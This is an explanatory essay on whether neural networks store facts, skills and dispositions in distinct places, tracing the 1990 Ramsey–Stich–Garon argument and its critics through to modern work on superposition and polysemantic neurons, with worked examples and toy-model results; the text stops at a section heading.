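# Superposition, polysemantic neurons and whether neural networks store knowledge in distinct places

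## What it means for knowledge to be stored in one place

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a large collection of numbers. Training, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are right often enough. Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain billions of these numbers, and during training they learn facts, skills and mannerisms that nobody wrote into them. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about where in a network these things are, and whether it even makes sense to ask. Today, most work on the question is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field's uses in AI safety, which include editing what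 a model knows.

A piece of knowledge could be stored in a separable part of a neural network even if no single neuron or weight holds it. Networks often represent more properties of their input than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Some people conclude that no particular fact or skill has any part of the network to itself, but this confuses having no single neuron or weight with having no separable part at all.

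### Weights, activations and directions

The simplest networks consist of units in layers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the usual recipe. Each unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the products, and then usually puts the sum through some further function, for instance one that turns everything below a threshold into zero. Suppose a unit has two incoming weights, 2 and −1. If the sending units have activations 3 and 4, the sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, and the unit passes on 2. If the sending units have activations 1 and 4, the sum is −2, and the unit passes on 0. The activations differ from one input to the next, while the weights stay as training left them. (Parameter is the general name for a number that training fixes. Nearly all parameters are weights, so the two words are close to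 synonyms.)

Asking where a network stores knowledge means asking about its weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, call the weights a network's "only form of memory". Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, make the same point using the example of people who have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, as most people have, but have hardly ever thought about it. A pattern of activation can't be that belief, because the pattern exists only while the network is processing the relevant input.

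Almost all language models today are transformers, which stack many layers of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads mainly move information between positions in the text. MLPs transform the information at each position and, according to Barez and colleagues, often retrieve facts. Heads and MLPs both add their output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers read. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) treats each head and each MLP of a small language model, Pythia-1B, as one part with its own parameters. The model has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 parts.

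For superposition, a neuron is one unit of a layer that applies a nonlinear function such as the threshold above. The layer's activations can be pictured as a point in space, with one coordinate per neuron. With two neurons the space is a plane, and activations of 3 and 4 are the point (3, 4). A direction in that space is a fixed combination of neurons, and reading along it means taking a weighted sum of their activations. For the direction with weights 0.8 and −0.6, the point (5, 0) gives a reading of 4. The point (3, 4) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, even though both neurons are active.

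Researchers call a property of the input that the network represents a feature. They usually take it to correspond to a direction in activation space, which may or may not line up with a single neuron. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of a Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. When researchers forced its activation far above the normal range, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

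### A fact, a skill and a disposition

On Beckmann and Queloz's account, a model knows a fact when it has learned a connection between features, such as those for Michael Jordan and basketball player. A single feature is therefore not a piece of knowledge. A model shows that it knows Paris is the capital of France when it assigns a high probability to "Paris" after the words "The capital city of France is". The fact is stored in whichever weights turn a representation of France and of capitals into a representation of Paris.

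Closing brackets is a skill that requires matching each closing bracket to the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. After the string "( [ ]", for example, the correct closing bracket is ")". A network with this skill gets it right even for strings that never occurred in its training, so the skill can't be a list of stored answers. It has to be something more like a procedure, which may well need several layers that work in sequence.

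A disposition is a tendency that shows in answers on almost any subject, such as politeness. It is the hardest of the three to locate, since no particular prompt tests for it. Researchers have studied the disposition to refuse harmful requests more closely than politeness. They can make a model more or less likely to refuse by changing its activations along one direction, but Barez and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that the direction is the model's entire representation of refusal. Other structures in other layers may also contribute.

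"Content" is a convenient word for all three.

### Five things that "localized" can mean

Someone who says a piece of knowledge is localized is making at least one of the following claims, and people who disagree about localization are often disputing different ones.

- Single-unit storage: one neuron or weight holds one content and nothing else.
- Regional storage: a content depends mainly on a small, specifiable part of the network, such as a few layers, and other contents may depend on that part as well.
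- Exclusive storage: different contents occupy sets of parameters that do not overlap.
- Component storage: a content corresponds to one term in a sum that makes up the weights, even if that term touches every weight.
- Functional discreteness: a content can come, go or have effects on its own, while other contents stay unchanged or idle.

Single-unit storage is the old idea of the grandmother neuron, which fires when a person thinks of their grandmother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea seductive but naive, but researchers still test it. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports a search through seven language models for neurons tied to one person or thing, which found candidates in the early layers of all seven. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching on a single neuron was mostly enough to restore what the model knew about the matching entity. The causal evidence was weaker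 in the other six models. Even the Qwen2.5-7B result falls short of the definition of single-unit storage, which also requires that the neuron do nothing else.

Regional storage is a much weaker claim. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, traced the neurons that models use for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Tasks that engage the same brain network in people recruited overlapping neurons in the models, while tasks that engage different brain networks recruited distinct ones. This is evidence that whole families of tasks have their own regions, but it leaves open whether tasks within a family have any neurons of their own. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, had already described a similar arrangement for the brain, which they called "local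 at a global scale but global at a local scale". One module might deal with mental images and another with sentence structure, while two different images would be two patterns over the same units within a module.

A region can be necessary for a fact without being specific to it. If an early layer assembles a usable representation of France, ablating that layer, which means removing it or setting its outputs to zero, would destroy the fact about Paris along with everything else the model knows about France. A test for exclusive storage therefore has to check what else is affected. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes such a test. The method learns a mask that selects some of the model's parameters. Removing these parameters must ruin the model's performance on one fact in one kind of task, they must carry enough information to retrieve the fact from a corrupted prompt,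 and intervening on them must not affect other facts or the same fact in other tasks. The paper reports that such subsets exist. This comes close to exclusive storage, though the test covers only the other facts and tasks that somebody thought to include.

LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* recounts an old dispute in neuropsychology over how much one can infer from damage. Martha Farah (1994) damaged artificial neural networks in one spot and got selective deficits like those of patients with brain injuries. Because she took such networks to store everything in a distributed way, she concluded that a selective deficit doesn't prove the loss of a local store. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) replied that one has to examine a network's internal structure before assuming that its storage is distributed. They trained a network on a logic problem, worked out what each of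 its 16 hidden units did, and removed the units one at a time. The more local a unit's function was, the more severe and specific the deficit. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, and it implies that an ablation result should be read alongside an interpretation of what the removed part does.

Functional discreteness is a different sort of claim because it concerns what can happen to a content, not where the content is. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as one part of what they call propositional modularity, a thesis about the everyday notion of belief. They illustrate it with Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They also report their critics' example of a word processor, which may scatter the pieces of a sentence over many memory addresses. Someone who inspected the memory would struggle to say where the sentence was, but anyone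 who knew the right addresses could erase it and leave the other sentences intact. The sentence is functionally discrete, and even exclusively stored, though it isn't all in one region.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, goes further with an example from biology. The gene for sickle cell anaemia has a distinct role in heredity, but the chemical structure that realizes it may have no distinct role in biochemistry.

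Component storage takes a little arithmetic. A layer's weights form a matrix, and one can write any matrix as a sum of rank-one components, each made from one reading direction and one writing direction. The component takes a reading of the input along the first direction and produces an output along the second, in proportion to the reading. Here is a matrix of four weights as a sum of two such components:

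$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component on the right side of the equation responds to inputs along (1, 1), and the second responds to inputs along (1, −1). The full matrix turns (1, 1) into (2, 2) and (1, −1) into (4, −4). If we treat these as two stored items, both use all four weights, so exclusive storage fails completely. Yet subtracting the second component removes only the second item, even though it changes every weight. The input (1, −1) then produces (0, 0), while (1, 1) still produces (2, 2).

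The example is easy in two respects. First, its reading directions are at right angles, which is possible for two items in two dimensions but not for three, so with a third item, removing one could disturb another. Second, the same matrix can be split into rank-one components in infinitely many ways, such as column by column, so the existence of one such split means little. Component storage is an interesting claim only if the components match what the network actually uses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) looks for such components by requiring that few of them matter for any one input and that the rest can be removed without harm. The paper describes finding the "subset" of parameters that an input needs, but says it uses the word loosely, since the method divides up the values of the weights rather than sorting the weights into groups.

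### The argument in four steps

With these distinctions in hand, the case against localized knowledge goes as follows.

1. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons.
2. Contents that share neurons share the weights that store them.
3. Contents that share weights have no parameters of their own.
4. So a network does not store facts, skills and dispositions in distinct places.

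The later steps predate the current research on superposition. Hinton and colleagues wrote in 1986 that each connection strength helps to store many patterns, and that it is therefore "impossible to point to a particular place" where the memory for one item is. The same chapter describes how a network can store a new item without erasing the old ones. Training changes many weights very slightly, and the changes add up for the new pattern but mostly cancel for unrelated patterns. Hinton and colleagues thus expected items to be nearly discrete in function, although they denied that an item has a particular place.

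Step 1 concerns activations and doesn't yet cover weights. If it is true, it could refute single-unit storage as a general rule for neurons, because a layer with 1,000 neurons and 5,000 features cannot give each feature its own neuron. Several hundred features could still have one, so step 1 can't rule out a particular grandmother neuron.

Step 2 has to carry the argument from activations to weights, and from features to contents, which are different things if a fact is a connection between features. It could refute single-unit storage for weights and put pressure on exclusive storage. How much pressure depends on how far the sharing goes. Suppose one neuron responds both to France and to opening brackets. The weights that bring in the signal about France may come from one group of units and the weights that bring in the signal about brackets from another. Sharing a neuron then means sharing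 some weights and not others. Tim van Gelder, a philosopher who made shared resources the mark of distributed representation, held that such sharing comes in degrees, as LibreTexts reports. (He called it superposition too, in a broader sense than the one now current.)

Step 3 is properly aimed at exclusive storage, but it works only if the overlap is complete. If the fact about Paris uses weights 1 to 100 and a fact about Berlin uses weights 51 to 150, they share fifty weights, and each also uses fifty that the other doesn't. The phrase "parameters of their own" is also ambiguous. If it means weights that no other content uses, complete sharing rules them out. If it means any separable part of the parameters, step 3 would have to refute component storage as well, and the matrix of four weights shows that sharing alone can't do that. The argument would need a further premise about interference,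 the error that arises when one stored item partly activates the read-out of another.

The conclusion in step 4 has the same ambiguity because it uses the words "distinct places". If they mean exclusive storage, step 4 follows from step 3. The four steps don't rule out regional storage, which allows sharing by definition. To rule it out, an opponent would have to show directly that a content depends on most of the network at once. The steps don't rule out functional discreteness either, unless one adds that a content can change alone only if it has weights to itself. The sweeping version of the conclusion, that a content has no separable part of the network at all, requires regional storage and component storage to fail as well as exclusive storage.

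## The 1990 argument from distributed weights and the replies to it

The most careful defence of the sweeping conclusion is the 1990 paper by Ramsey, Stich and Garon. They argue that in networks of a certain kind every weight helps to store many beliefs, so nothing in the network could count as one particular belief. If human memory works the same way, they conclude, people don't have beliefs, just as nothing contains phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Philosophers call this view eliminativism. Stich had already raised the possibility in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). Smolensky had proposed that the numbers in a network correspond to features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use.

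One can assess the claim about networks without deciding whether people have beliefs.

### Beliefs at work and beliefs at rest

Ramsey and colleagues start from the ordinary view of beliefs, which they call propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs are semantically interpretable, functionally discrete, and causes of other beliefs and of behaviour. A belief is semantically interpretable if it has content and has its effects because of that content. For example, someone who believes that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and then learns that there is snow, will typically come to expect a late train.

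A person can gain or lose a functionally discrete belief on its own, like Henry's belief that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues mean that Henry can lose this belief while keeping the rest, not that he could hold it without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators. Egan accepts this with the small correction that beliefs tend to go in small clusters. In her version of the story, when Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone.

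A person can also draw a conclusion from one functionally discrete belief without using another that supports the same conclusion. Ramsey and colleagues illustrate this with Inspector Clouseau, who hears a butler say he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief is enough to infer that the butler is lying, but people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one Clouseau used. For example, he may have known about the hotel for months but drawn the inference from the train alone.

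The Clouseau case requires more than the Henry case does. When two stored contents are both relevant, it must be possible for one to be active on a particular occasion while the other is not. Older models of memory allowed for this. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. Deleting the node deletes only that proposition, and a search through the network may finish without reaching the node for "cats have paws".

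### Networks A and B

To show how different a neural network can be, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small one, Network A, to tell true propositions from false ones. It has 16 input units, four hidden units (units between input and output) and one output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases (constants added to the sums of the hidden and output units), for a total of 73 parameters. The training set contained ten true propositions and six false ones, each coded as a string of 16 ones and zeros. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified some propositions outside the training set, including "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

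Network A stores information about dogs, cats and fish, but according to Ramsey and colleagues, no distinct part of it represents any one proposition. Each answer draws on many weights, biases and hidden units, each of which helps encode many propositions. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a causal role in a particular answer.

Network B had the same design as Network A and was trained on the same propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, anyone could point to the node added for that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues report that the differences between Networks A and B are many and widespread, and don't correspond to any discrete belief.

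This is too strong, as one can see from the input codes that they published. Here are four of them:

| Proposition | Inputs 1–8 | Inputs 9–16 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | true |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

The first eight inputs code the animal and the last eight code the property. All seven properties in Network A's training set have codes that begin with two zeros, so inputs 9 and 10 are off for all sixteen propositions, and the eight weights from these inputs to the hidden units have no effect on the answers. In Network B, these weights affect the answer to only one training proposition, "Fish have eggs".

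One can even add "Fish have eggs" to Network A by hand, by setting each hidden unit's weight from input 9 equal to its weight from input 14 and its weight from input 10 to zero. "Fish have fins" and "Fish have eggs" both use inputs 1 to 4 and input 13, but the proposition about fins also uses input 14, while the one about eggs uses inputs 9 and 10. After the change, every hidden unit receives the same total from both propositions, so the network gives both the same output, which is above 0.9. The sixteen original answers don't change. Matching eggs to "Fish have legs" in the same way would make the network reject "Fish have eggs". The new weights play no role when the network processes "Dogs have fur", because inputs 9 and 10 are off.

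Training did not produce Network B in this way, and the trick works only because eggs happened to use inputs that nothing else used. A proposition like "Cats have legs" has no such inputs. The edit is also more like teaching the network a new word than a single belief, because it would make the network treat eggs like fins for dogs and cats too. Still, it shows that a network of this design can gain or lose a proposition without changing its answers to any of the others. The harder case is when two contents use the same inputs and the same weights.

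### The conditional thesis

Ramsey and colleagues claim only that if models like Network A are right about human memory, then eliminativism is right too. In 1990 they thought it too early to tell how well such models would do, and they point out that they "win by default" if the models are wrong. A critic of neural networks could accept the conditional and argue that because beliefs obviously exist, the models must be wrong. Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome this argument.

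The conditional also disarms the complaint that Network A is a toy. Critics had doubted that anyone could train such a network on a few thousand propositions, let alone a few hundred thousand. They had also pointed out that Henry can learn where the keys are from one sentence, whereas Network A needs retraining. If these complaints are fair, they show that the models are wrong about human memory, and the conditional survives. (Language models have since disposed of the worry about scale.)

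The thesis covers only networks that meet three conditions. Their encoding must be widely distributed. Their hidden units must be subsymbolic, a term Ramsey and colleagues take from Smolensky for units that are hard to interpret as symbols. Their builders must intend them as theories of how the mind works, rather than as accounts of how some more traditional theory is implemented.

The condition about distribution comes close to assuming the conclusion. Ramsey and colleagues define widely distributed networks as those in which one can't isolate the representation of particular propositions within the units, weights and biases. By that definition, such a network has no discrete part for each proposition. The dispute is over which networks fit the definition, and the conditional can't settle that. For Network A, their evidence is that diagrams of the weights show nothing that looks like a belief.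 This is weak evidence even for 73 numbers, because a code could depend on combinations of weights that mean nothing individually.

### Where a discrete belief might be hiding

Ramsey and colleagues discuss three versions of the objection that their networks do store propositions discretely, although this isn't obvious.

One version of the reply is that the code is merely hidden, like the scattered pieces of a sentence in a word processor's memory. Ramsey, Stich and Garon admit that they have no argument that comes close to ruling this out, and that if someone discovered such a code, "our argument would be seriously undermined". But they put the burden of proof on the critic, since the bare possibility of a hidden code is no reason to believe in one. That was fair in 1990, but researchers now have methods for splitting trained weights into components, which amount to a search for such a code.

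The concession implies a test for later research. A hidden code would have to be in the weights, since they persist from one input to the next. Removing one item would have to leave the others intact, as in Henry's case. Each item would have to be active on some inputs and idle on others, including some to which it is relevant, as in Clouseau's case. Researchers would also have to be able to say what each item represents. Evidence that one fact can be deleted without disturbing the others would therefore meet only part of the test.

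A more specific proposal identifies the belief with the pattern of activation that the proposition produces. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which one can treat as a point in a four-dimensional space. Other propositions have their own points. Ramsey and colleagues reply, as in the kangaroo example, that such patterns don't last. They add that a network has at most one of them at a time, while a person has an enormous number of beliefs at once. This reply seems decisive. It also means that even a clean, easily interpreted code in the activations would not by itself meet the test.

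The remaining proposal is that a belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Just as a dry sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water, Network A is disposed to end up at a certain point whenever it receives "Dogs have fur". Dispositions do last, but Ramsey and colleagues answer that they are the wrong kind of lasting state. Suppose a network reacts to one input and also has dispositions to react to two others, about the hotel and the train. They see no way to make sense of the idea that the train disposition helped cause the reaction while the hotel disposition did not. In their view, the state behind one disposition is "functionally inseparable" from the state behind another.

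This reply assumes what it needs to show. A description of how a network would react to an input doesn't specify what inside the network causes that reaction. A sugar cube will dissolve in water and burn in a flame. These two dispositions may depend on the same facts about its molecules or on partly different ones, and we can only find out which through chemistry. Likewise, whether two of a network's dispositions are separable depends on the weights that produce them, so the third proposal again raises the possibility of a hidden code.

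### Spread out and shared

The word "distributed" can mean that one content uses many weights or that one weight serves many contents. The word processor's sentence is distributed only in the first sense, because no other sentence uses its memory addresses. The argument depends on the second sense, as in van Gelder's definition, which requires several contents to be superposed on the same resources.

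Andy Clark, a philosopher with a much friendlier view of neural networks, called the same arrangement "superpositional storage". In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*, Stich (1994) explains the idea with networks trained to recognize many patterns. Many of the same units and weights help to recognize different patterns, so the information needed for one pattern lies on top of the information for the others.

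James McClelland and David Rumelhart had described a memory like this in 1985. In their model, each event leaves a trace by changing the connection strengths, and the traces of different events add up in the same connections. Someone who had kept a record of the changes could therefore subtract one event's trace. This would not always remove one memory cleanly, because each change corrects the errors that remain after the earlier ones, and later traces may rely on the one subtracted. But the example shows that storage can be thoroughly shared and still have parts, so superposed storage may consist of separate components that nobody has kept track of.

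### Whether everything stored in the same weights acts at once

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, challenged the inference from shared weights to shared activity. They read the 1990 argument as assuming that if the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, then every other representation encoded in them is active too. They offered a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread out.

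The four-weight matrix from the previous section shows how the assumption can fail. Both of its items use all four weights. When the input is (1, 1), every weight multiplies a nonzero number, so every weight is active in the ordinary sense. But the second item reads the input along (1, −1), which gives 1 − 1 = 0, so it adds nothing to the output.

A counterexample of this type works only if the same thing is both distributed and discrete. If a network had widely shared weights and a few hidden units that each switched on for a single content, its discreteness would come from those local units, and the shared weights would remain as entangled as before. The matrix avoids this problem because the idle item is itself spread over all four weights, but it has two other weaknesses. First, someone chose to split it into these two items, and a defender of the 1990 argument could say that the network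 really contains only four numbers. Second, the matrix is linear, so the contributions of its items add up. In Network A, the contributions meet inside hidden units that apply a nonlinear function, so what one item adds to the answer can depend on what the others are adding.

So Forster and Saidel seem right that the assumption is false as a general principle, though it may or may not be false of a particular trained network.

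Clark tried to answer the Clouseau question without finding any discrete states. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* reports his idea that a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. They wouldn't have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. Clark concludes that the belief about the crash was a cause and the belief about cats wasn't, even if the storage is "inextricably mushy".

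Stich replies that this test fails in the cases where the answer matters. Suppose Clouseau infers from the train alone that the butler is lying. If he hadn't known about the train, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. His belief about the train caused the inference, but it isn't true that he would have failed to reach the conclusion without that belief. Stich adds that such cases are common, since people often have several independent reasons for the same conclusion.

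Researchers can get around this problem in an artificial network. They can record what the part responsible for the hotel does during the actual inference, hold it to that activity, and then remove the part responsible for the train. If the conclusion disappears, it depended on the part responsible for the train. Such interventions are part of a method called causal abstraction. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this method to explain what it takes for a system to carry out a given computation over representations. Researchers map the steps of a proposed computation onto parts of the system and check that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching step would.

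But the researcher needs to know which parts those are. Clark's own test has a milder form of this problem. To ask what a network would do without the belief that cats have fur, one has to specify which change to the weights removes that belief. Countless changes would remove it, and some of them would also disrupt whatever leads to the phone call. The question has a clear answer only if some change removes the belief and little else, so the test still needs functional discreteness.

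### What networks with the same belief have in common

Ramsey and colleagues credit their second argument to Jerry Fodor. In everyday psychology, "believes that dogs have fur" is a projectable predicate, meaning one that can figure in lawlike generalizations. If we know that someone has this belief, we can predict things about them. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, as would indefinitely many others trained on slightly different lists. But according to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks share no projectable feature describable in terms of units and weights, and they form a "chaotically disjunctive set".

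Smolensky took up this part of the debate in *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology*. Swapping two of Network A's hidden units, together with all their weights, changes much of the table of weights without changing any of the network's answers. The four hidden units can be ordered in 24 ways, so 23 other networks have different weight tables but behave identically to Network A. If Networks A and B started training from different random weights, many of the differences between them would have arisen even without the proposition about eggs. Comparing the raw weights therefore overstates how different two networks are.

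All networks of this design that accept "Dogs have fur" also share a property that can be stated entirely in terms of weights. Given the input 11000011 00001111, they produce an output above 0.9. The settings of the 73 parameters that meet this condition form a region in the space of all possible settings. When a network learns "Fish have eggs" as well, its settings move into the region for that proposition without leaving the regions for the others.

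Ramsey and colleagues could fairly object that the condition just restates that the network gives the right answer. To count as a real kind, the networks in the region would have to share something that supports further predictions, such as which other propositions they will classify as true or which mistakes they will make after damage. Two networks are far too few to show whether the networks in the region share such a structure. The 1990 paper shows only that any common structure isn't visible in a list of weights.

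### Whether beliefs need a discrete structure at all

Egan concedes more to Ramsey and colleagues than their other critics do. She accepts that their networks lack discrete parts that represent single propositions, and that people ordinarily take beliefs to be causes. But she denies that the lack of discrete parts means no single belief plays a causal role, because a widely scattered state can have effects like any other. To reach their conclusion, Ramsey and colleagues would have to show that distributed representations have no effects of their own, and they don't attempt this.

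Egan then argues that their conclusion wouldn't follow even if they could show it. On her "minimalist" view, people take beliefs to be internal states that have contents and cause behaviour, and have no opinion on how the brain realizes them. Part of her evidence, from developmental psychology, is that children are proficient at explaining what others do by what they believe and want by the age of six or seven, when nothing suggests they have any view about cognitive architecture. Adults mostly agree about who believes what, although few have any idea what beliefs are made of. Bogdan (1993), in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, also denies that common sense is committed to a definite architecture of the mind.

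On the minimalist view, some discoveries could still show that people lack beliefs. Egan imagines a robot that behaves just like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and speech organs by remote control. The robot would have no beliefs behind its behaviour, since the causes of that behaviour lie outside it. She thinks no finding about the brain's design would show that people lack beliefs unless it revealed something like this.

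Egan uses the same view against an argument by Martin Davies about concepts. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that each is unmarried. Davies holds that the person counts as having the concept of a bachelor only if a single inner mechanism underlies both inferences. Distributed networks often have no such mechanism. In an example of Smolensky's, the patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar resemble one another but have no exact part in common. Egan replies that ordinary people have no view on whether a concept depends on a single mechanism.

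Whether she is right about ordinary people is an empirical question. Stich (1994) complains that philosophers, himself included, had been making claims about folk psychology without empirical work, and that only serious empirical work could settle what it contains. By then he had also lost confidence in the final step of the 1990 argument. In *Do True Believers Exist?* he points out that a theory can be badly wrong about something that exists. Inferring "there are no beliefs" from "common sense is wrong about beliefs" requires a theory of what the word "belief" refers to, and he had come to doubt that there is a correct one for cases like this. He thought it likely that eliminativism is neither true nor false.

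Egan's defence of belief seems sound, but it doesn't settle whether networks store knowledge in distinct places. If a belief needs no discrete structure behind it, a model can answer questions as a believer would and still have no part whose removal would erase a single fact.

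## Polysemantic neurons and superposition in activations

Ramsey and colleagues expected the hidden units of a distributed network to be hard to interpret individually. This is partly true of the much larger networks researchers have examined since. Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve in an image, but many respond to unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. The most popular explanation for such neurons is superposition, which is also step 1 of the argument against localized knowledge.

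### An observation and a hypothesis

Researchers can observe that a neuron is polysemantic by listing what makes it fire, without knowing the cause. Superposition is the claim that a layer as a whole represents more features than it has dimensions. Earlier researchers had suspected that this happens, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

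They assume that the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. In a layer with m dimensions, at most m directions can all be at right angles to one another. If there are more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a weighted sum that reads off one feature will also pick up traces of others, called interference.

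*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also requires that a stated method can recover the features from the activations, because assigning a direction to a feature doesn't mean that the layer represents it. The strongest evidence for superposition is a count of recoverable features that exceeds the number of dimensions. A list of neuron labels doesn't provide this evidence, even if each neuron has many labels.

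Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, since there aren't enough neurons to go round, but neurons can also be polysemantic for other reasons.

The simplest way for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition is a rotated basis, in which there are only as many features as dimensions but the features don't line up with the neurons. Take two neurons and two features, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both neurons respond to both features. But the directions are at right angles, since 0.8 × −0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so a weighted sum can read either feature without interference from the other, even when both are present. A layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee it. The residual stream of a transformer applies no such function, so there is no reason to expect its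 coordinates to match features.

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues show that polysemantic neurons can also form by accident during training, even when there are plenty of neurons for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity. Training starts from random weights, so a neuron may happen to respond slightly to two features, and training can then strengthen both responses. Penalties that push the network to use few neurons at a time can cause this, as can noise in the activations. If the neuron that initially responds most strongly to each of 100 features is random among 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features should share one (4,950 possible pairs, each with a chance of one in 1,000). The mathematical result, as summarized in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), is that a constant fraction of such collisions ends in polysemantic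 neurons. Lecomte and colleagues don't claim that incidental polysemanticity replaces the superposition explanation, since both could be at work in the same network.

The computation itself may also call for mixed neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a network with four neurons trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. One way to do this is to use the identity

$$xy=\tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\right]$$

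and approximate the two squares. The neurons then respond to x + y or x − y, and look polysemantic to someone who expected one neuron for x and another for y. One could reply that x + y and x − y are the real features here. This is fair, but it means that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on what one takes the features to be.

### The older and the newer meaning

Both features in the rotated pair above use both neurons, so they are superposed in van Gelder's older sense of sharing resources, but not in the modern sense. The same is true of the matrix of four weights that stores two items.

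Elhage and colleagues also find the phrase "distributed representation" ambiguous. They imagine sixteen items, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A local code would have a neuron for every combination, such as "red triangle". A second code, with four neurons for shapes and four for colours, separates the independent properties and is more distributed, because two neurons represent each item. A third code squeezes the items into four neurons that are each on or off, which gives exactly sixteen patterns. People have called both the second and third codes distributed. Elhage and colleagues add that when features are directions at right angles, every neuron can help represent every input even if there are no more features than dimensions.

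The difference matters because step 1 of the argument against localized knowledge uses the modern meaning, while the later steps use the older one. Features can share neurons without interfering, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Twenty features in five dimensions

In a real network, nobody knows the full list of features, so it is hard to tell whether there are more of them than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features. Each input to their toy model is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero, or absent, with probability S, called the sparsity. Otherwise it has a random strength between 0 and 1. At a sparsity of 90%, each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs.

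The model has to squeeze the n numbers into m dimensions and then recover them. It first computes h = Wx, where x is the input and W is a matrix with one column for each feature. The column is the feature's direction. It then reads the strength of each feature along that same direction, adds a bias, and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. The complete model is

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

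where x′ is the model's estimate of x. Reading each feature along its own direction makes sense because, if all directions had length 1 and were at right angles, it would recover every feature exactly. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains how to read the matrix WᵀW. An entry on the diagonal measures how strongly the model represents a feature, and an entry off the diagonal measures how much two features interfere.

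Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2$$

which is the squared error for each feature, weighted by the feature's importance I. In the basic experiment there are 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature has 0.7 times the importance of the one before it. The first feature therefore matters almost 900 times as much as the last.

Without the ReLU, the model represents the five most important features at right angles and drops the other fifteen, whatever the sparsity. The model with the ReLU does the same when every feature is always present. As the features become sparser, it represents more than five of them. At first, the most important ones keep a dimension each, while less important ones form antipodal pairs, in which two features have opposite directions. At high sparsity, all the features are in superposition. The results looked similar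 with 80 features in 20 dimensions. Several outside groups, including researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research, replicated the basic experiments, so there is little doubt about what happens in the toy model.

### Why rare features can share a dimension

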